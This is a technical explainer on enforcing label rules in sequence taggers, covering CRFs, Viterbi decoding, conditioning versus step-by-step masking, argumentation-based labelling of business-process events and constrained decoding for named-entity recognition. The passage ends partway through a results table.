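# Applying rules to a trained sequence tagger at inference time instead of during training

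## How a tagger produces labels and where a rule can be applied

Sequence tagging assigns one label to each element of a sequence, so the output is as long as the input (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Sequence Labeling for Parts of Speech and Named Entities*). A sequence tagger is a model that has learned to do this from labelled examples. The labels may be parts of speech for the words of a sentence, kinds of object for the frames of a video, or business activities for the events that an office system logs while handling a customer's request.

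The labels in a sequence usually depend on one another. In named-entity recognition, the task of finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text, a common scheme labels the first word of a name B, its later words I and all other words O. Under that scheme an I can never come directly after an O, because an I must continue a name that has already begun. A behavioural constraint is a rule of this kind, about which labels may, must or must not occur, follow or precede one another. People usually know such rules before training the tagger. The tagger will learn many of them from its training examples, but an ordinary neural network does not guarantee that its output will obey them.

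Someone who knows the rule can therefore build it into training, or train as usual and apply the rule at inference time, when the trained model receives an input and computes its output. Both approaches produce a neuro-symbolic system, which combines a trained neural network with explicit rules or logical reasoning. *From Statistical Relational to Neural Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Marra, Dumančić and colleagues, 2021) compares 22 such systems. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), most researchers who apply logical rules to models that generate sequences piece by piece have so far done so at inference time, and only a few in training.

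### From scores to a sequence

The simplest neural tagger outputs a separate probability distribution over labels for each position. It may use the entire input to score each position, but it does not take the neighboring labels into account. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore the product of its labels' probabilities. Suppose a tagger for two-element sequences gives label A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4 at step 1, and C 0.1 and D 0.9 at step 2. The sequence probabilities are then 0.54 for A D, 0.36 for B D, 0.06 for A C and 0.04 for B C. Picking the top label at each step is enough to find the best sequence, A D.

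A conditional random field (CRF) puts the neighbouring label back in. It gives a score s to each label together with the label before it, adds these scores up along the sequence, and turns the total into a probability by comparing it with the totals of all other sequences:

P(y|x) = exp( Σᵢ s(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ, x, i) ) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y a sequence of labels, and Z(x) the sum of the same exponential over every possible label sequence. The model therefore normalises once, over whole sequences, without producing a probability for each label at each step along the way. A CRF can learn from its pair scores that I hardly ever follows O. But a learned score is finite, so a sequence containing an illegal pair with a very low score can still win if the rest of the sequence scores highly enough. Lester, Pressel and colleagues (2020) write in *Constrained Decoding for Computationally Efficient Named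 Entity Recognition Taggers* that a CRF "promotes, but does not guarantee" coherence. A CRF is also slower to train, because the work of computing Z(x) grows with the length of the sentence times the square of the number of labels, while the work of computing a per-step tagger's loss grows with the length alone.

Once pairs of labels have scores, the top label at each step no longer adds up to the best sequence. Listing all the sequences is hopeless. With four types of entity the B-I-O scheme has nine labels, and a sentence of 20 words then has about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ possible labellings. The standard way out is the Viterbi algorithm, which exploits the fact that each score looks back by only one label. It moves from left to right and stores, for every label j at every position t, the score of the best path that ends there:

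vₜ(j) = maxᵢ [ vₜ₋₁(i) + s(i, j, x, t) ]

The algorithm also stores a pointer from each value to the label i that gave the maximum. At the end, it takes the highest value in the last column and follows the pointers back. The 20-word sentence requires 19 × 81 = 1,539 sums.

One can run Viterbi by hand on the two-step example, multiplying probabilities where a CRF would add scores. The first column holds 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. In the second, C gets the larger of 0.06 (from A) and 0.04 (from B), and D gets the larger of 0.54 (from A) and 0.36 (from B). The highest value is 0.54, at D, and its pointer leads back to A. The forward algorithm adds the incoming values instead of taking the largest, to get the total over all paths. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) shows how both algorithms extend to CRFs from hidden Markov models, an older family.

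### Adding a rule

Suppose now that A must be followed by C. The best sequence, A D, breaks the rule.

An output may never break a hard constraint, while a soft constraint only lowers the score of outputs that break it. In *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, Wang, He and colleagues (2023) subtract a fixed amount μ from the score of every rule-breaking output. If μ is infinite, those outputs get a probability of exactly zero, which makes the constraint hard. Marra and colleagues explain that an infinite weight likewise makes a weighted logical clause strict. In the example, a μ of 1 multiplies the 0.54 of A D by 1/e, and after rescaling A D has 0.302 and B D leads with 0.547. Any μ above about 0.41 puts B D ahead. A finite μ suits a noisy constraint, which is a rule that the correct labels themselves sometimes break.

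For a hard rule K there is a standard way to say what the tagger's probabilities become once one knows that K holds. It is called conditioning on the rule:

P(y|x,K) = P(y|x) / P(K|x) if y satisfies K, and 0 otherwise

P(K|x) is the total probability that the tagger gives to sequences that obey the rule. In the example it is 0.36 + 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.46. Dividing each sequence's probability by this total gives 0.783 for B D, 0.130 for A C and 0.087 for B C. The division preserves their relative probabilities, so B D is still nine times as probable as B C.

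The rule changes the label at step 1, even though A was more probable there before the rule was applied. Choosing A now requires choosing C at step 2, and the tagger gives C a probability of only 0.1. The evidence at step 2 is much stronger than the evidence at step 1, and conditioning on the rule allows it to affect the label at step 1.

Barring the move from A to D in the Viterbi table gives this result without listing the sequences. The best score for C is still 0.06, from A, the best score for D is now 0.36, from B, and the pointers lead back to B D. The forward algorithm with the same move barred gives 0.1 + 0.36 = 0.46, which is P(K|x). For rules about adjacent labels, exact conditioning therefore takes about as much computation as ordinary CRF decoding. For rules that depend on labels further back, the table must also keep a record of what the rule still requires, which an automaton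 can supply.

### Masking one step at a time

A more obvious way to obey the rule is to go from left to right and take the best label that is still legal at each step. At step 1 that is A. At step 2 the rule forbids D, so the output is A C. This output obeys the rule but is a poor one, because the tagger gave it 0.06, a sixth of what it gave B D.

The same thing happens if the tagger samples labels at random, removing the illegal ones at each step and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. After A, removing D, which had probability 0.9, raises C's probability from 0.1 to 1, so the tagger outputs A C 60 percent of the time.

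| Sequence | Tagger alone | Soft rule, μ = 1 | Conditioned on the rule | Masked step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A D | 0.540 | 0.302 | 0 | 0 |
| B D | 0.360 | 0.547 | 0.783 | 0.360 |
| A C | 0.060 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.600 |
| B C | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.087 | 0.040 |

*AdapTrack* (2025) gives the general reason. Masking divides a sequence's probability by the total probability of the legal labels at each step in that sequence. These totals differ between sequences, so they do not cancel when comparing two sequences. In this example, masking divides the probability of A C by 0.1 and the probability of each sequence that begins with B by 1.

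The problem is best known from language models, which write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Engineers often use masking to make these models follow a grammar. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem with strings of five binary digits, all 32 equally probable, and a grammar under which a string that starts with 0 must be 00000. Seventeen strings are legal, so conditioning gives each of them a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because half of all strings start with 0 and masking then forces the remaining digits to be 0. In *Attention Meets Reachability*, Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove that a masked output that reaches its end is always legal, but that its probability generally differs from the one conditioning would give. In their counterexample, the masked model starts with the letter b 40 percent of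 the time, compared with about 6 percent under conditioning.

Even the guarantee depends on what the mask checks. If the example had a second rule, that the last label must be D, then A would have no legal continuation, and a mask that looks only for violations so far would choose A and get stuck. To keep the guarantee, the mask must allow a label only if the sequence can still be completed legally.

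To correct this, Özgü and colleagues multiply each candidate's probability by the chance that the model, continuing freely from that candidate, would end in a legal output. In the two-step example, that chance is 0.1 after A and 1 after B, so 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.06 and 0.40, or 0.130 and 0.870 after rescaling, which are the exact conditional values. *GrammarRL* (2026) calls the exact computation "generally impractical" for a language model, where every token depends on all the tokens before it, and Özgü and colleagues train a small auxiliary model to estimate the chance. A tagger that scores only single labels and adjacent pairs can compute it exactly in one right-to-left pass over the table, at least with rules about neighbours. Masking such a tagger greedily reduces accuracy and saves very little computation.

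### Where the rule can act

The rule can be applied in the training loss, to the model's output distribution during both training and use, during the search for the best output, or after the output is complete.

A constraint penalty is a term in the training loss that grows with the probability the model gives to rule-breaking outputs. In the example that probability is 0.54, and training would reduce it by making A or D less probable for this input. The best-known penalty, the semantic loss, is −log P(K|x), which is 0.78 here. Since the penalty needs no correct labels, it can also be computed on unlabelled inputs, which are usually plentiful. After training, the model produces its output in the ordinary way, without the penalty, so it follows the rule only to the extent that training has changed the weights to do so.

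Constrained training goes further and computes the loss from the conditioned distribution. Suppose the correct answer is B D. The ordinary loss is −log 0.36 = 1.02, while the constrained loss is −log 0.783 = 0.25, because the rule already excludes A D and the weights don't have to. The model must then be used with the same exclusion. Wang and colleagues call this the on-training approach, as opposed to the post-training approach, which applies the rule only after the model is trained.

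*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) presents an alternative to conditioning that also fits here. Its layer takes the output variables in a fixed order and shifts each distribution just far enough to make a legal value the most probable. If the rule requires a value with probability 0.3 and the most probable alternative has 0.5, the layer changes them to 0.405 and 0.395. The result always complies with the rule, but it depends on the order. In the two-step example, working from left to right keeps A and then has to promote C, while working from right to left keeps D and promotes B.

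Constrained inference keeps the trained weights unchanged and searches only the legal outputs for the best one. The Viterbi table with a barred move is one form. A more general form is the integer linear program, a search for whole numbers that maximise a sum under linear inequalities. *The Integer Linear Programming Inference Cookbook* (Srikumar and Roth, 2023) gives recipes for translating any logical rule into such inequalities. The example needs four variables, A, B, C and D, each equal to 1 if the tagger's output contains that label and 0 if not. The recipes give A + B = 1 and C + D = 1, because each step has one label, and A ≤ C for the rule. With the logarithms of the probabilities as scores, the best solution is B D.

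The last option is to let the tagger finish and then repair its output. *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, 2026) does this with a solver that returns the nearest compliant output, which for yes/no labels is the one with the fewest labels changed. This kind of repair needs only the tagger's labels, so it works even when the tagger's internal scores are inaccessible. The drawback is that it ignores how probable each repair is. In the example, A D is one change away from both A C and B D, so the two tie, although B D is six times as probable. A repair procedure that used the probabilities to break the tie would be close to constrained inference.

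### What to ask of each case

Choosing whether to apply a rule during training or at inference time raises four questions: whether the method guarantees that the labels follow the rule, whether it raises or lowers accuracy, what resources it requires, and whether the rule can be changed without retraining.

Unlike the other methods, the penalty does not guarantee compliance. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) compares the semantic loss with a layer whose predictions satisfy the formula by construction. With the penalty, consistency rarely reached 1, and on Sudoku puzzles it stayed between 0.23 and 0.42. Whether that matters depends on the use. Konathala and colleagues mention a system that recommends combinations of drugs, where one forbidden pair invalidates the whole recommendation, however good the system is on average. A guarantee covers only the rule, so an output can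 comply fully and still be wrong, as A C probably is.

If the correct sequence obeys the rule, conditioning raises its probability or leaves it unchanged, because the formula divides by P(K|x), which is at most 1. If the rule is noisy and the correct sequence breaks it, that probability drops to zero. How much accuracy can improve in practice depends on how often the tagger would have broken the rule.

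Buleshnyi and colleagues measured this on artificial tasks in which the outputs are sets of yes/no labels and every correct output satisfies a randomly generated logical formula. On moderately tight formulas, a plain network violated the formula in 10.46 percent of its outputs, and repairing them raised accuracy by 3.86 percent. The gain shrank as training data grew, from 6.14 percent with 400 examples to 1.70 percent with 16,000. A layer that applied a heuristic correction during training did worse, with a gain of 0.02 percent at 400 examples and a loss of 1.31 percent at 16,000. A network that was not given the formula but predicted each label from the ones before it did best, gaining 9.40 percent with 400 examples and 3.91 percent with 16,000. In the tests on moderately tight formulas, it violated the formula in only 1.12 percent of outputs. *Constraint-aware Learning of Probabilistic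 Sequential Models for Multi-Label Classification* (2025) also reports evidence that expressive models of this type learn constraints from data.

So more data or a better model would have provided part of a rule's benefit anyway. These tasks may also make repair look slightly better than it is, since the generator can use the same nearest-output operation to make its own data comply.

Training and inference with constraints require different computations. Constrained training needs P(K|x) for each training example. For arbitrary logical rules, computing it is a #P-complete counting problem, for which nobody knows an efficient general method. Constrained inference needs only the single best legal output. Finding it is still NP-hard in general, but Srikumar and Roth observe that off-the-shelf solvers often do so quickly. Exact methods can still fail on large problems. When Konathala and colleagues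 tested several systems on finding paths across 30 × 30 maps, the exact ones ran out of time and the approximate ones produced valid paths less than 7 percent of the time, while their own layer always produced a valid path.

The clearest advantage of applying a rule at inference time is that it can be changed later. One edits the barred moves or the inequalities, and the next output obeys the new rule. Srikumar and Roth cite this separation of knowledge from learned scores as one reason integer programs are popular in language processing. A penalty applied during training builds the rule into the weights, so changing the rule requires retraining. With constrained training, one can change the exclusion without changing the weights, but the weights have adapted to the old one. Training a network with A D excluded does not teach it to make A D improbable, so A D may well score highest if the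 rule is later lifted.

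## Interpreting business-process events with a tagger and an argumentation reasoner

Process mining analyses the logs that computer systems keep while an organisation handles its cases. Most of its methods assume that every logged event belongs to a known activity, but many logs record small operations, and the same operation can occur in several activities. *Argumentation meets Process Mining* (Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that works out which activity each event came from while the case is still running. This is a sequence tagging problem, with the events as input and the activities as labels. The 2021 tool relied on rules alone. In 2025 the same group added a trained tagger and applied the rules only at inference time.

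The group's running example is a hospital trace, the recorded sequence of events for one case. Its four events are a blood sample, a blood pressure measurement, a temperature measurement and the insertion of a cannula. Each of the first three can happen during pre-hospitalization, pre-surgery or post-surgery, but the cannula insertion can happen only during pre-surgery. There are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to label the trace.

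Two rules narrow down the possible readings. Pre-surgery must come immediately after pre-hospitalization, and pre-hospitalization must start with the blood sample and end with the blood pressure measurement. In one candidate reading, pre-hospitalization produces the first three events and pre-surgery produces only the cannula insertion. In another, each activity produces two events. Both readings put the activities in the right order, but the first is ruled out because its pre-hospitalization ends with a temperature measurement.

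The second reading is the only one of the 27 that is possible. The cannula insertion belongs to pre-surgery, which must begin right after pre-hospitalization ends. Pre-hospitalization can end only with the blood pressure measurement, so pre-surgery begins at the third event, and the blood sample must start pre-hospitalization.

### Rules that leave the rest open

Rules like these make up a declarative process model, which allows any sequence of events that breaks none of them. An imperative model, such as a flowchart, allows only the sequences it sets out. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022), in *Declarative Process Specifications*, give the example of university admissions. An applicant must create an account before registering for a selection round and cannot receive a rejection after an admission, but may upload certificates at any point before enrolling.

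Di Ciccio and Montali use Declare, a language with templates for such rules. The template Response(a, b) requires a b at some point after every a. The trace c a a c b satisfies it, as does b c c, because it contains no a. The trace b a c c violates it. Precedence(a, b) allows a b only if an a came before it.

Fazzinga's group uses similar rules but adds a time limit T, counted in steps, which may be infinite:

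- A must-constraint, A ⇒ B₁ | … | Bₖ, requires one of the B activities to start within T steps after A ends.
- A not-constraint, A ⇒ ¬B, forbids B to start in that window.
- A precedence constraint, A₁ | … | Aₖ ⇐ B, allows B to start only if one of the A activities ended within the previous T steps.
- A negative precedence constraint, ¬A ⇐ B, forbids B to start if A ended within the previous T steps.

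The model also specifies which activities can start a case and the maximum number of times each activity can occur. In the hospital example, the rule that pre-surgery comes immediately after pre-hospitalization is a precedence constraint with T = 1.

The rule about how pre-hospitalization starts and ends belongs to a separate mapping, which records which activities each type of event can come from and whether the event can be the first, middle or last step of each activity. Such a rule connects input to output, because it mentions both an event and a label. The group counts this among the differences between its system and others such as semantic probabilistic layers, which give probability only to outputs that satisfy a logical formula. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because for any one trace the mapping lists the labels that each event may take, and conditioning works as before.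 But the list changes from trace to trace, so a single formula about labels alone cannot express the mapping.

### Readings as positions in a debate

The group finds the valid readings using abstract argumentation, a formal model of debate that P. M. Dung introduced in 1995. An abstract argumentation framework is a graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows show which arguments attack which. It represents only the attacks, not the content of the arguments.

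A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. It defends a member if, for every argument attacking that member, the set contains an argument that attacks the attacker. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is admissible. A preferred extension is an admissible set that cannot be enlarged and remain admissible. Intuitively, it is a complete position that a debater could hold against all objections.

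A small example shows how this picks out the valid readings. Suppose C must start in the step right after A ends, and consider five arguments about events 5 and 6:

- *last*: event 5 is the last step of A
- *middle*: event 5 is a middle step of A
- *C*: event 6 starts C
- *B*: event 6 starts B
- *objection*: event 5 cannot be the last step of A, because C does not start at event 6

An event can have only one reading, so *last* and *middle* attack each other, as do *C* and *B*. The objection attacks *last*, and *C* attacks the objection.

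The readings of the two events can be combined in four ways. The sets {*last*, *C*} and {*middle*, *C*} are both preferred extensions. In the first, *C* defends *last* by attacking the objection to it. The third preferred extension is {*middle*, *B*, *objection*}, in which *B* defends the objection by attacking *C*. The remaining combination, *last* with *B*, breaks the rule and is not admissible, because neither member attacks the objection. The three preferred extensions are therefore exactly the three valid readings.

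The group proved that this match holds in general for the graphs it builds. In *Traces via Abstract Argumentation*, Fazzinga, Flesca and colleagues describe the additional arguments this requires. For each event, there is an argument that the event has no reading. This argument attacks the readings of the neighbouring events, and only a reading of the event itself can counter it, so an admissible set that reads one event has to read them all. Other arguments attack readings that make an event the middle step of an activity that has not started, or part of a third instance of an activity that has not had a second. If the trace has no valid reading, the only admissible set is the empty one.

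An analyst can ask whether a reading of an event is credulously accepted, meaning that at least one preferred extension contains it, or sceptically accepted, meaning that all of them do. In the example, *middle* is accepted credulously but not sceptically, so it is possible but not certain. If event 6 were of a type that C never produces, the argument *C* would drop out of the graph and no argument would counter the objection. The only preferred extension would then be {*middle*, *B*, *objection*}, and it would be certain that event 5 was a middle step.

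The graph also explains why each rejected reading failed, by identifying the attack that nothing could counter. The group's prototype computes both answers and explanations with an existing argumentation solver, μ-toksia. Fazzinga and colleagues consider earlier tools unsuitable for work such as auditing and security management because they return a single "optimal" reading without giving a reason.

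### Combining the tagger with the reasoner

The rules alone give an unordered list of valid activities for each event. If most types of event can come from many activities, the list may say little. The tagger supplies an order. It is a neural network that takes in the events so far and outputs a probability for every activity as the source of the newest event. When an event arrives, the combined system does the following:

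1. The reasoner saves a copy of its argument graph and then adds every reading of the new event that the mapping allows.
2. The tagger computes its probability for each activity.
3. For each activity, the reasoner checks whether at least one valid reading of the trace assigns the new event to it. If none does, the activity's probability becomes zero.
4. The system smooths each remaining probability p to (pN + γ) / (N + γn). Here n is the number of activities, γ is a small constant, and N sets how much weight the tagger's estimate has relative to γ.
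5. The system keeps the k most probable activities and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.
6. The reasoner returns to the saved graph and adds only the readings that involve the activities kept in step 5.

The analyst then sees the ranked activities and can put queries to the reasoner.

Suppose the tagger gives A a probability of 0.6, B 0.3 and C 0.1, and B has no valid reading. Without smoothing, A gets 0.6/0.7 = 0.857 and C gets 0.143. With γ = 0.001, the value the group used, and N = 1, A gets 0.856 and C gets 0.144. Smoothing matters when the tagger has put all its probability on B, because removing B and rescaling the rest would then mean dividing by zero. With smoothing, A and C each get 0.5, so the system falls back on the rules, which allow both but don't rank them.

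For a single event this is almost the same as conditioning on the rules, but over several events it is not. In the earlier two-step example, the tagger prefers A to B and then D to C, but A must be followed by C. At step 1 the algorithm ranks A first. At step 2, D keeps its 0.9 and also ranks first, because B followed by D is a valid reading. The two top-ranked labels therefore form a sequence that the rule forbids, even though each appears in some valid reading.

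The group says that its query results are guaranteed to comply with the constraints. This is true of each answer on its own, but taking the top activity for every event could produce an illegal trace. Setting k = 1 would prevent that, but the algorithm would then drop B at step 1 and have to choose C next, giving the same poor output, A C, as greedy masking. The algorithm also checks only whether an earlier reading is possible and ignores the probability the tagger gave it. Conditioning would give D a probability of 0.783 at step 2 rather than 0.9, because D depends on B having come first.

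### What a rule can settle before the trace ends

A must-constraint concerns events that have not happened yet, so a running trace may not have permanently satisfied or violated it. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes four states of a constraint. A constraint is permanently satisfied or violated if no continuation of the trace can change the verdict. It is temporarily satisfied or violated when the verdict would hold if the trace stopped now, but some continuation would reverse it.

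De Giacomo and colleagues track these states by turning each rule into a finite-state automaton, which moves from state to state as it reads events. Response(a, b) needs only two states. In the first, no b is due and the rule is temporarily satisfied. An a moves the automaton to the second, where the rule is temporarily violated until a b arrives. The automaton can always switch between the two, so neither verdict becomes permanent while the case is running. A rule that forbids b after a has a third state, which the automaton enters when it reads the forbidden b and can never leave.

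The group's four types of constraint differ in the same way:

| Rule | When a violation becomes permanent | Can it exclude a label for the newest event? |
|---|---|---|
| Must, finite T | T steps after A ends, if no B has started | Yes, at the last step of the window |
| Must, infinite T | When the trace ends | No |
| Not | When B starts inside the window | Yes |
| Precedence | When B starts and no A ended in the previous T steps | Yes |
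| Negative precedence | When B starts and A ended in the previous T steps | Yes |

Even where the last column has a "yes", the reasoner excludes a label only if every possible reading of the earlier events leads to a violation. A must-constraint with no time limit can't exclude a label by itself before the trace ends, but it might do so together with another rule.

The hospital trace has the same difficulty. A reading that assigns the first two events to post-surgery remains valid through the temperature measurement. The cannula insertion then rules it out, because pre-surgery needs a pre-hospitalization just before it. By then the analyst may already have seen post-surgery ranked first for the blood sample. The argument graph uses the new evidence for later events, but the algorithm does not re-rank earlier ones. Building the rules into training would not solve this, since a tagger that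 labels events as they arrive cannot use later ones.

The delay also makes step 5 of the algorithm risky. Suppose k is 1 and the tagger prefers post-surgery for the blood pressure measurement. The system then discards pre-hospitalization for that event, and two events later the cannula insertion has no valid interpretation. The group acknowledges that keeping only k candidates can lose information and compares the procedure to beam search, which extends only the best few partial solutions at each step. It considers the loss acceptable because the procedure is faster.

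A monitor of the kind De Giacomo and colleagues built takes the activities as known and checks whether the case has broken a rule, whereas the reasoner assumes the rules were followed and infers the activities. This makes it hard to use one rule for both purposes on the same trace. Suppose the staff skipped pre-hospitalization and all four events in the hospital trace belonged to pre-surgery. The reasoner would reject this reading, because no pre-hospitalization comes before pre-surgery, and would report as certain that the first two events were pre-hospitalization. This would hide the skipped step, which an auditor would most want to find. The reasoner detects a deviation only when no compliant reading exists.

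An analyst who suspected this could remove the precedence constraint and query the trace again. The 2021 design by Fazzinga and colleagues supports such what-if questions.

### The experiments

The group tested the combined system on synthetic traces modelled on a real process at an Italian regional agency. The process has 16 activities and 16 event types, and each event type can come from one to five activities, with an average of 2.5. The process follows six must-constraints, four not-constraints and two precedence constraints. A generator produced 30,000 traces from this description, with 10,000 at each length of 20, 40 and 60 events.

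The researchers trained two kinds of tagger on 80 percent of the traces. The first, an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, processes the trace event by event and keeps a summary of earlier events. The second, a plain feed-forward network, takes as input only a fixed window of 3, 5, 7 or 10 events. The researchers first compared the tagger alone, the tagger with the mapping from events to activities, and the tagger with the full reasoner. A revised version of the study also tested the reasoner alone.

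The tagger with the reasoner was the most accurate in every comparison. It did best with windows of three or five events, and with the five-event window its accuracy was about 20 percent higher than that of the tagger alone. The mapping alone helped much less, so most of the gain came from the rules about how activities start, end and follow one another. The LSTM did very poorly by itself, and the reasoner improved it greatly. These results may not be typical of LSTMs, because the group trained this one for 10 passes over the data and the feed-forward networks for 50, at the same learning rate.

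The reasoner was certain to help. The generator made every trace obey the same rules and mapping that the reasoner uses, so the correct activity always had a valid reading. Step 5 never discarded a valid activity either, because k was set to the largest number of activities that any type of event can come from. The tagger's first choice therefore stayed first whenever it was correct. Only the size of the gain is informative, and it depends on how weak the tagger was. This setting of k also leaves the trade-off between speed and lost information untested.

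Comparing the system with the reasoner alone shows what the tagger contributes. The group estimated how far down an unordered list an analyst would have to read to reach the correct activity, then subtracted that activity's position in the ranked list. Over a whole trace, ranking saved about 5 positions for 20 events, nearly 15 for 40 and more than 20 for 60, or between a quarter and about three-eighths of a position per event. The saving could not have been large because the lists were short. In a random ordering of two or three candidates, the correct one is on average at position 1.5 or 2.

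The group also trained taggers on random samples of 20 percent or more of the training traces. Every method that used a tagger became less accurate with less data, but the one with the reasoner declined much more slowly. Buleshnyi and colleagues found the same pattern when they repaired the outputs of networks on artificial tasks. The rules supply information that a tagger trained on few examples has not learned.

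The researchers also varied how many activities each type of event could come from, using three datasets with values of 2, 3 and 4. All the methods became less accurate as this number increased. The combined system stayed ahead, and its lead over the simpler methods grew. Its lead over the reasoner alone was smaller than on the main dataset. The researchers suggest the tagger's lower accuracy on the new data as a possible reason, since a weaker tagger adds less to the rules, even though it gains more from them.

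A prediction with the reasoner took about one second on average, roughly a thousand times as long as one with the tagger alone. Nearly all of that time goes to the reasoning, since the mapping added no noticeable time and the reasoner took about as long without the tagger as with it. The group considers a second acceptable in business analysis, where people may wait tens of seconds for a result. Relabeling an archive would be slow, since at that rate the 1.2 million events in the 30,000 synthetic traces would take about two weeks.

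A Viterbi table is much faster for rules about neighbouring labels, but it is poorly suited to some of the rules in this process. To enforce the caps, it would have to record how many instances of each activity had already begun. With up to five instances of each of 16 activities, there could be as many as 6¹⁶ combinations of counts, or about 2.8 trillion. A smaller table that ignored the caps might still have caught most violations, but the group did not try one.

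### Why the group kept the rules out of training

The researchers give two reasons for applying the rules at run time. They want the answers and explanations to be trustworthy, which requires them to comply with the rules. They also want analysts to be able to change the rules between sessions without retraining the tagger.

The first reason counts against a constraint penalty but not against constrained training, which gives the same guarantee. The second reason is stronger. An analyst who asks what a trace would mean under a different rule wants an answer within seconds and may ask several such questions in a row, so retraining a network for each one would be impractical.

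Reusing the tagger in this way assumes that it has learned enough about the general behaviour of the process, and that the changed rules describe particular variants or uses of that process. The group states this assumption in a footnote. It is plausible when a rule becomes stricter, because the reasoner then removes more activities and the tagger's ranking of the others is probably still useful.

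It is less plausible when a rule is relaxed. Suppose that in all the training traces pre-surgery came directly after pre-hospitalization. The tagger may have learned to give pre-surgery a probability of 0.001 anywhere else. If the hospital drops the rule, the reasoner will accept pre-surgery in other places, but smoothing with N = 1 raises its probability only to about 0.002, which leaves it at the bottom of the list. The problem is worse for an entirely new activity, since the tagger has no output for it. Even when the rules are left out of the training loss, the tagger's weights can still reflect them because it learns from traces that obey them.

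The experiments do not test this assumption, because the rules stayed the same in training and in use. The group also did not compare its system with a tagger trained under the constraints, so we cannot tell from the results whether applying the rules later lowers or raises accuracy. A fair comparison would give both taggers the same small sample of traces and apply the same reasoner to their output. It would also have to include some traces that break the rules, because some real traces do. On those traces, the reasoner could remove the correct activity and might make the tagger's output less accurate.

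The group acknowledges two limits. When few rules are known, the reasoner can correct little of the tagger's output. It also can't use a rule that holds only most of the time, such as one activity directly following another in 80 percent of cases, unless the tagger has learned it.

For processes with very few labelled traces, the researchers plan to change the training in one of two ways. The first is to train on unlabelled traces and penalise the tagger for spreading its probability over many activities. This penalty would make the tagger more decisive without using the rules, whereas the semantic loss could use the same traces to teach it the rules. The second is to ask an expert to label a few more traces, chosen partly by how often the reasoner rejects the tagger's predictions on them. The rules would then influence which examples the tagger learns from, but would still not be part of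 the training loss.

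## Forbidding illegal label transitions in named-entity recognition

Named-entity recognition has simpler rules than the hospital example, and they come from the label notation rather than from how staff work. A tagger labels one word at a time, but a name like World Boxing Council has three words, so the labels must show where each entity starts and ends and what type it is.

The B-I-O scheme labels each word as the beginning (B) of an entity, inside (I) one or outside (O) any, and attaches the entity's type to the B or I. CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of labelled news text, has four types: person (PER), organisation (ORG), location (LOC) and miscellaneous (MISC). That makes nine labels and 81 ordered pairs. An I must continue an entity of its own type, so it can't follow O (4 pairs) or a B or I of another type (24 pairs), which makes 28 of the 81 pairs illegal. A sentence also can't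 start with an I.

Many taggers use a finer scheme, IOBES, which adds E for the last word of an entity and S for an entity of one word. After a B or I, the next label must be an I or E of the same type. After an O, E or S, it must be O or the start of a new entity. With four entity types there are 17 labels, and 192 of the 289 possible transitions are illegal. This is about two thirds of them, compared with about one third under B-I-O.

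An illegal label sequence has no agreed meaning. *DeformAr* (2025) describes two repairs that scoring programs make, turning the unexpected I into a B or discarding the invalid entity. *iobes* (2020), which presents a software library for these schemes, points out that the same labels can yield different entities under different conventions.

*Masked Conditional Random Fields for Sequence Labeling* (Wei, Qi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example where both repairs for an illegal label sequence fail. A tagger with a CRF labelled "World Boxing Council" as B-MISC I-ORG I-ORG, but the whole phrase should have been labelled MISC. Changing the first I-ORG to B-ORG gives two entities, "World" and "Boxing Council". Discarding the illegal part leaves only "World".

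### Removing the illegal path with a transition table

Suppose a tagger without a CRF makes the same mistake, with these probabilities:

| Word | B-MISC | I-MISC | B-ORG | I-ORG | O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Boxing | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Council | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

Choosing the most probable label for each word gives B-MISC I-ORG I-ORG, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2, or a log score of −1.61. This sequence is illegal because I-ORG cannot follow B-MISC. A transition table, also called a mask, forbids such sequences by adding 0 to the score for each legal pair of adjacent labels and a large negative number, such as −10,000, for each illegal pair. The one illegal pair here lowers the sequence's score to −10,001.61.

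Viterbi decoding then finds the best remaining sequence. At "Boxing", the best path to I-MISC comes from B-MISC and has a probability of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The path to I-ORG can now come only from B-ORG and has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At "Council", these probabilities fall to 0.128 and 0.025, so the output is B-MISC I-MISC I-MISC.

Viterbi's choice depends on how confident the tagger was about each word. If it had given "World" 0.5 for B-MISC and 0.4 for B-ORG, the MISC reading would score 0.08 and the ORG reading 0.10, and Viterbi would choose ORG. Masking from left to right would choose MISC in both cases. Neither method requires the tagger to have seen the table during training.

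### Replacing the CRF with a mask

Lester and colleagues proposed this method in 2020 as a substitute for the CRF. They suspected that neural networks had become so good at using each word's context that a CRF did little more than enforce the encoding scheme. If so, one could train the tagger with ordinary per-word cross-entropy loss and apply the scheme's rules during decoding.

They compared two taggers built on a bidirectional LSTM, a network that reads the sentence in both directions. One had a CRF. The other was otherwise identical but used cross-entropy in training and the mask in decoding, which they call constrained decoding. Both used IOBES. They tested the taggers on CoNLL-2003, WNUT-17 (noisy text written by internet users), OntoNotes (a larger corpus with 18 entity types) and Snips (spoken commands, in which the tagger looks for details such as a song title). The scores are F1,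 averaged over ten runs. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted entities that are correct) with recall (the share of true entities that the tagger finds).

| Dataset | Types | CRF | Mask in decoding only | Ambiguous words settled by the previous label | Entities with an unambiguous last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
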